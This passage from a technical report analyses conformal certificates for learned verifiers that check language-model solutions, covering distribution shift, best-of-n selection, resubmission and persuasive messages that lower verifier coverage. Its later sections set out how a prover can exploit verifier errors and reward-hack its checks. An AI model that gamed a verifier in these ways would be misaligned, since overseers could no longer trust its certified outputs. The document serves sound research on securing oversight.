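When the target was the base error, the probe accepted more than either readable score for all seven models, averaging 1.8 times as much as word probabilities and 3.3 times as much as the J-lens score. To test whether the readable features contained the same information, Balaji used a linear regression to predict the probe's score from 119 of them. The prediction had an AUROC of 0.63, against 0.75 for the probe. Subtracting the prediction from the probe's score left a remainder with an AUROC of 0.66, so the probe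 captured something that a linear combination of those features missed. A non-linear combination might recover more of it, and more training data could narrow the gap, since the training set for the most accurate model contained only 4 to 12 wrong solutions.

### What an operator should report

Balaji himself points out that his result does not count against validity. Validity is a claim about all calibration draws, including those that end in abstention, not about the issued certificates specifically.

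The parameter δ bounds the probability, over random calibration sets, that the procedure issues a wrong certificate, and no distribution-free procedure could guarantee much more. Suppose half of all solutions are wrong and the scores are unrelated to correctness. Every threshold then has an error rate of 50 per cent, so any certificate for a lower target is wrong. By chance, a calibration set can still contain few enough errors for the procedure to issue one. This may happen rarely, but every certificate issued under this distribution is wrong. An operator acts only on issued certificates, and therefore should not treat δ as the chance that a certificate it has received is wrong.

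Balaji recommends reporting the firing probability next to the acceptance rate, and not treating validity as evidence about issued certificates when the firing probability is at most δ. The error among accepted cases should be calculated only from the occasions when the procedure fired, because averages that count abstentions as zero error can make a procedure look safe when it just seldom accepts anything. An operator who cares about particular subgroups should also report the number of accepted cases and errors in each.

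The firing probability must be estimated, for example by repeatedly splitting the labelled data. Before using any calibration labels, Balaji also predicted it from the same simulation that sets the starting point of the floor-started sequence. At three quarters of the base error, where the mean firing rate was 28 per cent, the predictions were off by 10 percentage points on average but ranked the 21 pairs fairly well.

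For Qwen3.5-4B with the probe and a target of 12.2 per cent, such a report would give a firing probability of 62 per cent. When a certificate was issued, it would fail with probability at most about 16 per cent, and the verifier would accept about 63 per cent of solutions. For Qwen3-1.7B with the probe and a target of three quarters of its base error, the firing probability would be 9 per cent, and the report could give no bound on the probability that an issued certificate fails.

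## Exchangeability and ordinary changes in the data

Every guarantee so far assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. That assumption can fail even if nobody is trying to fool the verifier, for example when users bring harder problems or a developer updates the prover.

### Exchangeable and independent

Exchangeable cases need not be independent, as the urn of marbles showed. Independent cases are exchangeable only if they all come from the same distribution. If a teacher sets a harder problem each week, the answers can be independent, but they are not exchangeable, because later answers are more likely to be wrong.

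The data are not exchangeable if the calibration set has several solutions to each problem and the test point is a single solution to a new problem. Solutions to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together, so each calibration solution is correlated with others in the set and the new solution is not. Swapping the new solution with a calibration solution therefore changes the joint distribution.

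Ignoring this can make a certificate much less reliable. With 500 accepted calibration solutions, a 5 per cent target and δ = 0.10, a threshold passes the binomial test with at most 18 errors. Suppose the 500 are really ten solutions to each of 50 problems, and all ten solutions to a problem are right or wrong together. Then 18 errors or fewer means at most one failed problem. If the true error is exactly 5 per cent, the probability of this is

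0.95⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 0.28,

so the threshold passes 28 per cent of the time instead of at most 10. This is why Balaji used only one solution per problem at a time. He drew it afresh for each random split, so the other solutions still contributed to his averages.

### When the problems get harder

The better verifier in the running example accepts 90 per cent of right solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Suppose these rates stay the same, but the prover is given harder problems and its base error rises from 20 to 80 per cent.

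| | Base error 20% | Base error 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 720 of 800 | 180 of 200 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 of 200 | 40 of 800 |
| False acceptance rate | 5% | 5% |
| Joint error | 1% | 4% |
| Selective error | 10/730 = 1.4% | 40/220 = 18% |

The verifier is as good as before, but its selective error is 13 times as high. In terms of odds,

odds that an accepted solution is wrong = (0.05/0.90) × odds that any solution is wrong.

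This verifier would meet a 5 per cent target until the base error reached about 49 per cent. A bound on the false acceptance rate would hold throughout.

In practice the verifier often gets worse as well. Balaji fitted scores and thresholds to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and applied them unchanged to the same models' answers on science exams, common-sense questions and logic puzzles. The target was each model's base error on GSM8K. The base error on the new benchmark was above the target in 45 of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and score, and in 40 of those 45 the error among accepted answers was above it too. In the other 27 combinations, the new task was easier and the error among accepted answers never exceeded the target, but accepting every answer would also have met it.

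The median error among accepted answers was 0.94 times the new base error, compared with 0.23 times at a base error of 80 per cent in the table above. Balaji's verifiers had therefore lost most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the certificate did not show this. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, also report that standard conformal prediction fails when the domain changes.

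### Reweighting the calibration cases

The table shows a label shift, in which the proportions of right and wrong solutions change but each kind looks the same as before. An operator who knows the new base error can correct for it by giving each wrong calibration solution a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each right one a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The accepted solutions then count as 40 wrong and 180 right, which gives the new selective error of 18 per cent. The operator can then look for a stricter threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* credits the conformal version of this method to Podkopaev and Ramdas.

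The operator can estimate the new base error from the acceptance rate, without new labels. The acceptance rate falls from 73 to 22 per cent, and if the verifier still accepts 90 per cent of right solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones, the base error must be (0.90 − 0.22)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.80. This method would not have worked in Balaji's transfers, where the verifier's acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions also changed.

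Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, treat a different case. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label for a given input does not. Let w(x) be the density of input x in the new data divided by its density in the calibration data. The method gives calibration case i the weight

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

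where x is the new input, and takes as its threshold the smallest nonconformity score at which the weights of the cases at or below it add up to 1 − α. If no score reaches that total, the set includes every label.

The proof adapts the rank argument. Given the n + 1 cases without their order, the probability that case i is the new one is proportional to the new density at xᵢ times the calibration densities of all the other cases. Dividing by the product of the calibration densities of all n + 1 cases leaves w(xᵢ), so the probability is proportional to w(xᵢ) rather than equal to 1/(n + 1).

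Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables and a coverage target of 90 per cent. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2 per cent of unshifted test cases but only 82.2 per cent after they changed the mix of inputs. Using the true ratio w raised coverage to 90.8 per cent. They also estimated w by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If p is the classifier's probability that an input is new, p/(1 − p) is proportional to w. Coverage with these estimates was 91.0 per cent.

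The guarantee holds only if the weights use the true ratio and every kind of input in the new data could also have appeared in the calibration data. Even then, uneven weights make the calibration set less informative. Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration problems are algebra and 200 are geometry, and the new data have the opposite mix. The weights are then 0.25 for algebra and 4 for geometry, and the effective number of cases is about 308 by a common rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw². *KMM-CP* (2026) warns that ratios estimated with a classifier can vary widely when the two data sets overlap little.

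For written solutions, the assumption about labels holds if the input is the full text of the problem and the solution, because that text determines whether the solution is right. But the ratio then compares the probabilities of whole texts, which makes it very hard to estimate. The ratio for the verifier's score alone is much easier to estimate, but the assumption about labels can then fail. In the running example, the chance that an accepted solution was wrong rose from 1.4 per cent before the change to 18 per cent afterwards.

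*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies reweighting to a stream of prompts whose topics keep changing. Like the method of Cherian and colleagues, it deletes doubtful claims from answers. It receives no feedback on which of the remaining claims were false. It runs several estimators of the ratio over different stretches of time and combines them to reweight the calibration cases for each new prompt. Hu and colleagues prove that the average rate of answers with a false claim approaches the target as the numbers of prompts and calibration cases grow. The proof assumes that the ratio never exceeds a fixed bound and that a given answer to a given prompt always has the same chance of containing a false claim. In the paper's tests, CoFact met its target more reliably than methods that assume exchangeability.

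Reweighting for covariate shift also assumes that the new distribution does not depend on the calibration data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. Reweighting therefore does not cover shifts that the verifier causes.

### Bounding the lost coverage

An operator who cannot estimate the ratio may still be able to bound the loss of coverage. The total variation distance between two distributions is the most that any event's probability can differ between them. If all calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case comes from another at distance d, the probability that the set misses the new label changes by at most d, so set coverage falls by at most d.

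In the running example, d is 0.6 because the share of correct solutions falls from 80 to 20 per cent. Coverage could therefore fall from 90 to 30 per cent, so the bound is too weak to be useful.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound for data that change gradually. The operator gives each calibration case a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, usually higher for recent cases. If the cases are independent and dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case, the loss of coverage is at most

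2(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration cases and the distance grows by 0.0001 with each case further back. With equal weights, the bound is 10 percentage points. If each case gets 0.99 times the weight of the next more recent case, the bound falls to about 2 points, but the weights add up to about 99 instead of 1,000, so the threshold is less precise.

These weights do not depend on the data, unlike weights based on a density ratio, and they do not reduce coverage if the data are exchangeable. Barber and colleagues tested the method on records of electricity use in Australia. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the 90 per cent target for long periods, while that of the weighted version stayed close to it. The operator usually does not know the distances and has to judge from experience whether the drift is slow enough. *Non-Exchangeable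 Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to conformal risk control.

Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that uses only the distances between the nonconformity scores. Its bound on lost coverage can be zero even when selective error rises sharply. Suppose a verifier judges every solution, accepting 90 per cent of the correct ones and rejecting 90 per cent of the incorrect ones. Its set coverage is 90 per cent at any base error. But when the base error rises from 20 to 80 per cent, its selective error rises from 2.7 per cent (20 of 740 accepted solutions) to 31 per cent (80 of 260).

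At a fixed threshold, selective error rises most when accepted wrong solutions replace accepted right ones. The increase can be as large as d divided by the old acceptance rate. For the better verifier, a distance d of 0.05 could raise selective error from 1.4 to 8.2 per cent.

### Adjusting the threshold after each decision

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change, but they require the true label after every decision. Their method replaces the fixed error level α with a working level αₜ. Let errₜ be 1 if the prediction set at step t misses the true label and 0 otherwise. The update is

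αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the working level, which makes the next set more cautious, and a correct set raises it slightly.

Adding up the updates from step 1 to step T cancels all the intermediate levels and leaves

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(Tα − (err₁ + … + err_T)).

Rearranging gives the telescoping identity

(err₁ + … + err_T)/T − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The right-hand side shrinks as T grows because the working level cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1. The set includes every label when the level is below 0, so it cannot miss and the level rises. The set is empty when the level is above 1, so it must miss and the level falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

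Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With α and α₁ both at 0.10, the average error can exceed the target by at most 0.105/(0.005T), which is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 decisions and 21 after 100. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the sets fluctuate more.

In a test on forecasts of the daily volatility of 12 stock prices, a fixed level strayed far from the 90 per cent coverage target on four of the stocks, in one case during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive level stayed close to the target over two-year windows for all 12.

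The identity involves no probabilities, so it holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an opponent chooses. But it limits only the long-run average error. A procedure that returned every label nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would also have an average error of 10 per cent. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds over shorter periods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a variant that adapts faster and keeps the long-run guarantee.

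The need for labels is a bigger obstacle for verifiers. If someone marks every solution after the verifier judges it, the verifier saves time but little labour. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed labels and labels that arrive in batches as open problems.

Kotte tested fixed and adaptive acceptance thresholds in 16 transfers between data sets, for example from trivia questions to questions people typed into Google. The target error rate was 10 per cent, and the base error on the new data was between 40 and 84 per cent. The abstention floor implies that any valid method would have had to withhold at least 33 to 82 per cent of the outputs, depending on the transfer. The fixed threshold exceeded the target in 14 of the 16 transfers, and so did the adaptive threshold at each of seven step sizes. In the runs that met the target, nearly all outputs were withheld.

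The adaptive result is hard to interpret. Kotte's printed update lowers the acceptance threshold after an error, so the verifier accepts more, whereas Gibbs and Candès's rule does the opposite. Even with the correct sign, the update would not control selective error, because it counts an abstention as zero loss, which makes the long-run average loss the joint error.

Kotte also tested a monitor that receives the true label of every case, even those where the verifier abstains, and accepts work only while the labels so far certify that the target is met. It did not exceed the target in any of the 16 transfers. He proves that a procedure that receives labels only for accepted work cannot give such a guarantee under arbitrary shifts unless it accepts nothing. It has to accept some work of a given kind before it can detect that such work is now wrong.

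### Calibrating for the new conditions

Operators who can anticipate the new conditions can include them in the calibration data. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, assume the operator has labelled cases from several sources, such as algebra and geometry problems. Their method computes a prediction set from each source and returns every label that appears in at least one set. Set coverage then meets the target for any mixture of the sources. The verifier can accept a solution only if the label "wrong" appears in none of the sets, so it may abstain often. The guarantee does not extend to a new kind of problem.

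Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested whether methods that delete doubtful claims still meet their targets when conditions change. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered answers from the smaller model Qwen3-4B, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, most noticeably on mathematics problems.

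They also replaced 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the true claims in test answers with distractors, plausible false claims written by GPT-5 nano. They kept a distractor only if the model judged that it might have written the claim itself, so this is a harsher test than most ordinary drift. The share of fully factual answers dropped sharply as the number of distractors rose.

When distractors made up 25 per cent of the test claims but only 10 per cent of the calibration claims, factuality was still far below the target. Raising the calibration share to 25 per cent brought factuality up to roughly the target. But the scores could not separate distractors from true claims, so the threshold became much stricter and many more answers lost all their claims. An answer with no claims left counts as factual in this measure.

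## Why a prover that selects against the verifier breaks the guarantee

An adaptive prover shifts the data towards whatever the verifier accepts, and that includes some wrong solutions. The argument that this breaks the guarantee has three premises:

1. The bound covers only solutions drawn in the same way as the calibration solutions.
2. At almost any useful threshold, a learned verifier accepts some wrong solutions, which the calibration prover seldom writes.
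3. An adaptive prover can submit those solutions much more often.

It follows that selective error can approach 100 per cent without any change in the scores or the threshold.

The theorems hold only for one way of drawing solutions. Let R_π(λ) be the selective error at threshold λ when the prover is π. If the calibration solutions come from π, a binomial certificate guarantees that the chosen threshold λ̂ satisfies R_π(λ̂) ≤ α with probability at least 1 − δ. It puts no limit on R_π′(λ̂) for a different prover π′. Newer methods have the same restriction. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) lets the threshold vary with the prompt, but its guarantee still assumes exchangeable prompts and a fixed generator that writes all the candidates.

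In the running example, the verifier accepts 25 wrong solutions out of 1,000, which a 5 per cent target permits. Even if calibration found no accepted errors, the verifier could still accept wrong solutions. If the prover writes a certain kind of wrong solution once in 1,000 attempts, 37 per cent of calibration sets with 1,000 solutions will not contain it.

The prover can make every accepted solution wrong even if it has wrong solutions that the verifier accepts for only some of the problems. It submits those solutions and, on the remaining problems, submits work on which the verifier will abstain. This lowers the acceptance rate.

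A prover can select against the verifier without any bad intent from its developer. The developer may draw several solutions to each problem and submit the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n selection. Reinforcement learning with the score as the reward can change the distribution of submitted solutions much more.

### Repeating one error

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that an adversary who finds one input that a classifier gets wrong can repeat it. The error rate on the adversary's inputs is then 100 per cent, however low it was on ordinary ones. This is true even if the learner knows in advance that the correct labels follow a rule from a particular simple class.

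Abstention does not help if the classifier fixes in advance which inputs it will decide, because the adversary can find one it gets wrong and repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten letters, then imitated a spammer by finding test images it got wrong and putting many copies of them in the test set. They point out that every earlier abstention method would fail on such a test set because, unlike their algorithm Rejectron, none used the unlabelled test inputs to decide where to abstain.

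A solution to one mathematics problem rarely answers another, so a prover usually cannot repeat it word for word, but it can repeat a pattern, such as an invalid algebraic shortcut. The damage then depends on how many problems the pattern fits.

### How quickly best-of-n finds an error

Suppose a verifier accepts half of a prover's solutions to every problem. One solution in 1,000 is wrong but always gets the highest score, and all the other accepted solutions are right. The selective error is 0.1/50 = 0.2 per cent, so a 5 per cent target is easy to certify. If the prover draws n solutions and submits the one with the highest score, it submits a wrong one with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

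| Solutions drawn (n) | Wrong solution submitted | Acceptance rate | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 99.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 100% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 100% | 95% |

The selective error passes 5 per cent at n = 52. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to prove that best-of-n can do badly when the scores are imperfect. In the proof, a response with probability 3/N appears among N draws more than 95 per cent of the time.

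The increase has a limit. Let q be the joint error of a single draw. Best-of-n submits one of its n draws, so its submission can be wrong and accepted only if at least one of the draws is. The probability of that is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities, so

joint error under best-of-n ≤ nq.

If q varies between problems, the inequality holds for each problem and therefore for the average. The proof makes no assumption about the scores or how the prover chooses among its draws. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses a density ratio to express the same fact, that best-of-n makes no output more than n times as probable as it is in a single draw.

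The actual increase can be much smaller. If one problem in 1,000 always leads to an accepted wrong solution and the other problems never do, the joint error stays at 0.1 per cent for every n.

Selective error also rises by a factor of at most n if the prover submits its highest-scoring draw. The highest of n scores clears the threshold at least as often as a single score does, so the acceptance rate cannot fall. An operator could therefore certify a target of α/n and keep selective error at or below α for any prover that submits the highest-scoring of up to n draws. This requires many more calibration cases. With a 5 per cent target, δ = 0.10 and n = 32, the number of accepted cases needed for certification when none is an error rises from 45 to 1,473.

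A prover that chooses differently can raise selective error much faster. Suppose that every problem in the running example has the same mix of solutions, with a joint error of 2.5 per cent, and that the prover can identify which of its solutions are wrong and which the verifier would accept. The prover draws ten solutions. If any is wrong but would be accepted, it submits that one. Otherwise, it submits one that the verifier would not accept, if there is one. The joint error rises to 22 per cent, which is within the limit of 25 per cent. But an accepted solution is right only if all ten draws are right and would be accepted, which happens less than 0.1 per cent of the time. More than 99 per cent of the accepted solutions are therefore wrong.

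The operator can cap the factor by doing the selecting itself. An early example is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top few per cent of options instead of taking the best one. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises Jessica Taylor's proof that picking from the top 10 per cent raises the expected cost at most tenfold. Sriraman and Block analyse a similar rule for language models: draw N responses and pick one at random from the best N/M. The factor is then at most M, however large N is. In the example with 1,000 draws, picking at random from the top 100 lowers the chance of submitting a wrong solution from 63 to 1 per cent. A prover that selects only for acceptance gains nothing by following this rule.

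### A certificate under best-of-32 selection

Balaji measured how selection affects real certificates, using Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-4B on grade-school problems that he had not used to train the scores. He dropped problems with fewer than 32 usable solutions, which left 149 problems for Qwen3.5-4B and 243 for Qwen3-4B. He used half of the problems to calibrate a threshold on single, unselected solutions, with the 20-way split of δ = 0.10. He then applied the threshold to the highest-scoring of n solutions for each problem in the other half, with n between 1 and 32. The targets were 16 and 10 per cent, below the models' base errors of 20 and 11 per cent on these problems.

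The table covers the four model-score pairs that produced a certificate in at least 2 per cent of the 1,000 random splits. Each value is the error among accepted solutions divided by the target, so a value above 1 means the error exceeded the target.

| Model and score | Splits with a certificate | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, word probabilities | 3.1% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
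| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 13.6% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B, word probabilities | 9.3% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 4.5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |

In three of the four cases, the error started below the target and ended 12 to 52 per cent above it. The largest increase, for the probe on Qwen3-4B, was by a factor of 1.75, far less than the 32-fold rise that the bound allows. Best-of-n also selects high-scoring correct solutions, and nobody was searching specifically for errors. The figures are rough because they come from two models and from the few splits that produced a certificate.

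The exception is the probe on Qwen3.5-4B. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can respond to stronger selection on an imperfect score: improve steadily, improve then decline, decline then improve, or decline from the start. Selection with this probe steadily reduced the error of the submitted solutions, to 12 per cent at n = 32. With the probe on Qwen3-4B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and then fell by about 3 percentage points.

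An operator who counted failures over all the splits would not have noticed a problem. The error among accepted solutions exceeded the target in at most 5.6 per cent of splits, below the permitted 10 per cent, because no solutions were accepted in most splits. For three of the four pairs, certificates were so rare that every one could have failed without breaking the 10 per cent limit.

### Calibrating on selected solutions

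An operator who knows how the prover selects can apply the same selection to the calibration data. For best-of-32, the operator draws 32 solutions to each calibration problem and has only the highest-scoring one marked. The calibration solutions and the new submission then come from the same process, so they are exchangeable again.

Jin and Ren give a general version in *Confidence on the Focal*, for cases that a rule selects from a larger batch. For each selected case, they build a reference set of the calibration cases that the rule would also have selected if the two had swapped places. If the rule selects the 100 highest-scoring cases in a batch and the cut-off is 0.95, the reference set is the calibration cases that score above 0.95. Given that the rule selected a case, that case is equally likely to be any member of the group made up of itself and its reference set, so the usual rank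 argument gives the target set coverage for selected cases.

The theorem covers any selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases. But the operator has to run the rule on the swapped data, and so has to know what the rule is. A strict rule can also leave very few calibration cases in the reference set.

In the same experiment, Balaji also calibrated on selected solutions. The certificate was valid again, but the verifier accepted very few solutions. The table gives the average acceptance rate, counting splits without a certificate as zero.

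| Model and score | n = 1 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, word probabilities | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 8.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, word probabilities | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 2.6% | 0.0% |

Acceptance rose only for the probe that had made the submissions more accurate, and fell by about 90 per cent or more in the other three cases. The corrected certificate also applies to only one kind of selection. If the operator calibrates for 32 draws but the prover makes 1,000, the calibration solutions again differ from the submissions.

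### Secret and randomised thresholds

Keeping the threshold secret does not stop the prover from adapting. Best-of-n uses only the scores, and a prover that cannot see the scores can keep submitting new solutions until the verifier accepts one.

Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard. On an easy problem, each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of producing a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and the verifier never accepts a wrong one. On a hard problem, every attempt is wrong, but the verifier accepts 4 per cent of them. With one attempt per problem, the selective error is 4.3 per cent. It rises to 25 per cent with up to ten attempts and to nearly 50 per cent with up to 100, because by then the verifier has accepted a wrong solution to almost every hard problem.

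*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in code. Models from 2023 and 2024 wrote programs until one passed a standard set of unit tests, and the accepted programs were then checked against a larger hidden set. For any single task, an accepted program is as likely to be wrong on the hundredth attempt as on the first. But the share of wrong programs among all accepted programs rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks quickly and the programs accepted for the remaining tasks were more often wrong.

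Drawing the threshold at random for each submission has a similar weakness. The highest-scoring solution passes any threshold that accepts anything at all. If a lower-scoring wrong solution passes 10 per cent of the time and the prover may resubmit it, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing at least once in 22 attempts. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, likewise argue that randomness can make a defence less secure than its deterministic counterpart.

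Randomness is more useful when the operator does the selecting. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) studies a version of best-of-n that adds noise to the scores before choosing. If the scoring errors are normally distributed, the average error of the response chosen this way approaches a finite limit as n grows, whereas under ordinary best-of-n it grows without bound.

### The cost of search

The factor-n bound partly supports the objection that search takes a lot of compute. If only one draw in a million is both wrong and accepted, a prover needs about 50,000 draws per problem to raise its joint error to 5 per cent.

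However, an ordinary calibration set is too small to show that accepted errors are that rare. Even if the verifier accepts no wrong solutions among 1,000 calibration cases, the upper bound on joint error at δ = 0.10 is 0.23 per cent. That bound guarantees a joint error below 5 per cent for only 21 draws. To cover 1,000 draws, the operator would need about 46,000 labelled cases without an accepted error.

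The bound also assumes that the prover draws fresh, independent samples from the calibration prover for every problem. If the verifier accepts the same error on many problems, the prover only has to find it once and can then reuse it. A prover that has trained against the verifier may need only one sample, since its outputs no longer come from the calibration prover's distribution.

Operators can limit the number of attempts instead of relying on their cost. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as 1 and an incorrect program that was accepted as −4. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they compared. But a prover with its own copy of the verifier can still search privately before submitting.

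### Recalibration

Another proposal is to recalibrate whenever the prover changes. The new certificate applies only to the prover that supplied the calibration data, so it fails in the same way if the prover then adapts to the new threshold.

Continuous updating can do better. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, consider an adversary that sees the full history of questions and verdicts before choosing the next case. In each round, the verifier draws its threshold at random from a grid, with probabilities learned from earlier rounds. It finds out whether an answer was right only if it accepted that answer. This feedback also applies to every lower threshold, since each would have accepted the same answer.

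Lee and colleagues use the same loss as Angelopoulos, in which an abstention costs α. They multiply it by a weight λ and add 1 for each abstention. They then divide the total by 1 + λ. Over T rounds, the learning algorithm's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed threshold by at most an amount called the regret. One threshold on the grid always abstains, so the algorithm can do worse than constant abstention by at most the regret. Rearranging that comparison gives

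wrong acceptances − α × acceptances ≤ (acceptances + (1 + λ) × regret) / λ.

With λ = √T and a regret of order √T, the right-hand side is also of order √T. Dividing it by the number of acceptances bounds the excess of selective error over α. This bound shrinks towards zero if the verifier accepts a steady share of cases. The first term alone allows an excess of 10 percentage points after 100 rounds and 1 point after 10,000.

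This guarantee holds against an adaptive prover, but it needs many rounds, someone to mark the accepted work, and a threshold that the prover cannot foresee. It also allows errors in early rounds, so it is consistent with Kotte's proof that labels on accepted work alone cannot keep the error within the target under arbitrary shifts. If a prover keeps submitting wrong answers with top scores, the verifier can meet the bound only by learning to abstain on nearly everything.

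### Verifiers that accept no errors

The argument fails if the verifier never accepts a wrong solution, because the prover then has no errors to exploit. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as an example. A proof checker tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules, so a prover can make unlimited attempts without getting an invalid proof accepted. If the checker fails to accept a valid proof, for example because it runs out of time, the prover usually just has to try again.

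Other checks that look exact can still accept errors. One coding task in Stroebl and colleagues' study asked for a program that returns the positive numbers in a list. One solution also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers. In mathematics, a checker that compares only final answers will accept faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with marking by hand and found that the gap between them persisted no matter how many solutions the models generated.

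Calibration cannot establish that a verifier never accepts an error, because even a perfect record on n accepted cases leaves the upper bound on its error rate above zero. That claim requires a proof about how the verifier works.

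## Provers that argue with the verifier or are trained against it

Best-of-n selection picks among solutions that the calibration prover could write. A prover can also add text that changes the verifier's score for a solution, and training can make it write errors that the verifier accepts but that were very rare during calibration. The factor-of-n bound covers neither case, because it assumes that every draw comes from the calibration prover.

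### Persuasion changes the score

Some language-model verifiers read other models' opinions, such as a prover's defence of its answer, before they give a verdict. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured how such text affects set coverage. Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions. The nonconformity score of each option was one minus the probability the model gave it. Hu and Su set a threshold for 90 per cent coverage using answers the models gave alone. Coverage fell to 74 per cent when they repeated the questions with six invented messages attributed to other models, all naming the same wrong option. It rose to about 94 per cent when the messages disagreed or all named the right option.

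They call this a score-mechanism shift, because the questions stay the same while the context changes the scores. Let s₀ be the score of the correct option when the model answers alone, s₁ its score after the model reads the messages, and τ the threshold. The loss of coverage is

Pr(s₀ ≤ τ < s₁) − Pr(s₁ ≤ τ < s₀).

The first term is the share of questions on which the messages push the correct option out of the prediction set, and the second is the share on which they bring it in. In one run these were 19.8 and 3.2 per cent, and their difference is the observed loss of 16.6 percentage points. The identity holds for any messages, but an operator who has seen only s₀ cannot use it to predict the loss.

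Coverage fell much more on some questions than on average. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities to make a single predictor, whose coverage fell from 90 to 76 per cent. On the tenth of questions where the correct option had only just made it into the set, coverage fell from 87 to 47 per cent. An attacker would need the answer key to find exactly those questions, but can do almost as well without it. Targeting the tenth of questions on which the system reported the least confidence cut their coverage from 92 to 52 per cent. Overall coverage fell only to 86 per cent, a drop that an operator watching the average could easily miss.

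Hu and Su also tested the rule that acts when the set contains one option and escalates otherwise. The predictor acted on 44.6 per cent of questions without messages and 9.2 per cent with them, so the rule escalated most of the disputed questions. But many of the remaining answers were wrong. Each test half had about 150 questions, and the messages changed the predictor's top answer from right to wrong on about 64 of them. In 12.1 per cent of those cases, the set contained only the wrong option. That makes about 8 wrong answers out of roughly 14 given, a selective error of more than 50 per cent. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, did worse, committing to the wrong option in 71 per cent of the cases where its answer flipped.

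### Why reweighting does not help

Reweighting for covariate shift corrects only for changes in the input distribution. Here the questions come from the same distribution, so every weight is 1 and the threshold does not change.

The operator could instead count the messages as part of the input, but then the calibration data contain no inputs like the new ones, so no finite weights can correct for the change. Adding some examples with messages would not solve the problem either, because the attacker can change the messages after seeing the operator's estimate, which leaves no fixed distribution to estimate.

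Calibrating each model separately did not restore coverage for three of the four, leaving it between 61 and 74 per cent. Calibrating on answers the models gave after reading the same kind of messages returned coverage to 90 per cent overall and raised it from 47 to 84 per cent on the vulnerable tenth. However, the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the system acted on only 3.6 per cent of questions. This method also requires the operator to know what kind of persuasion to expect.

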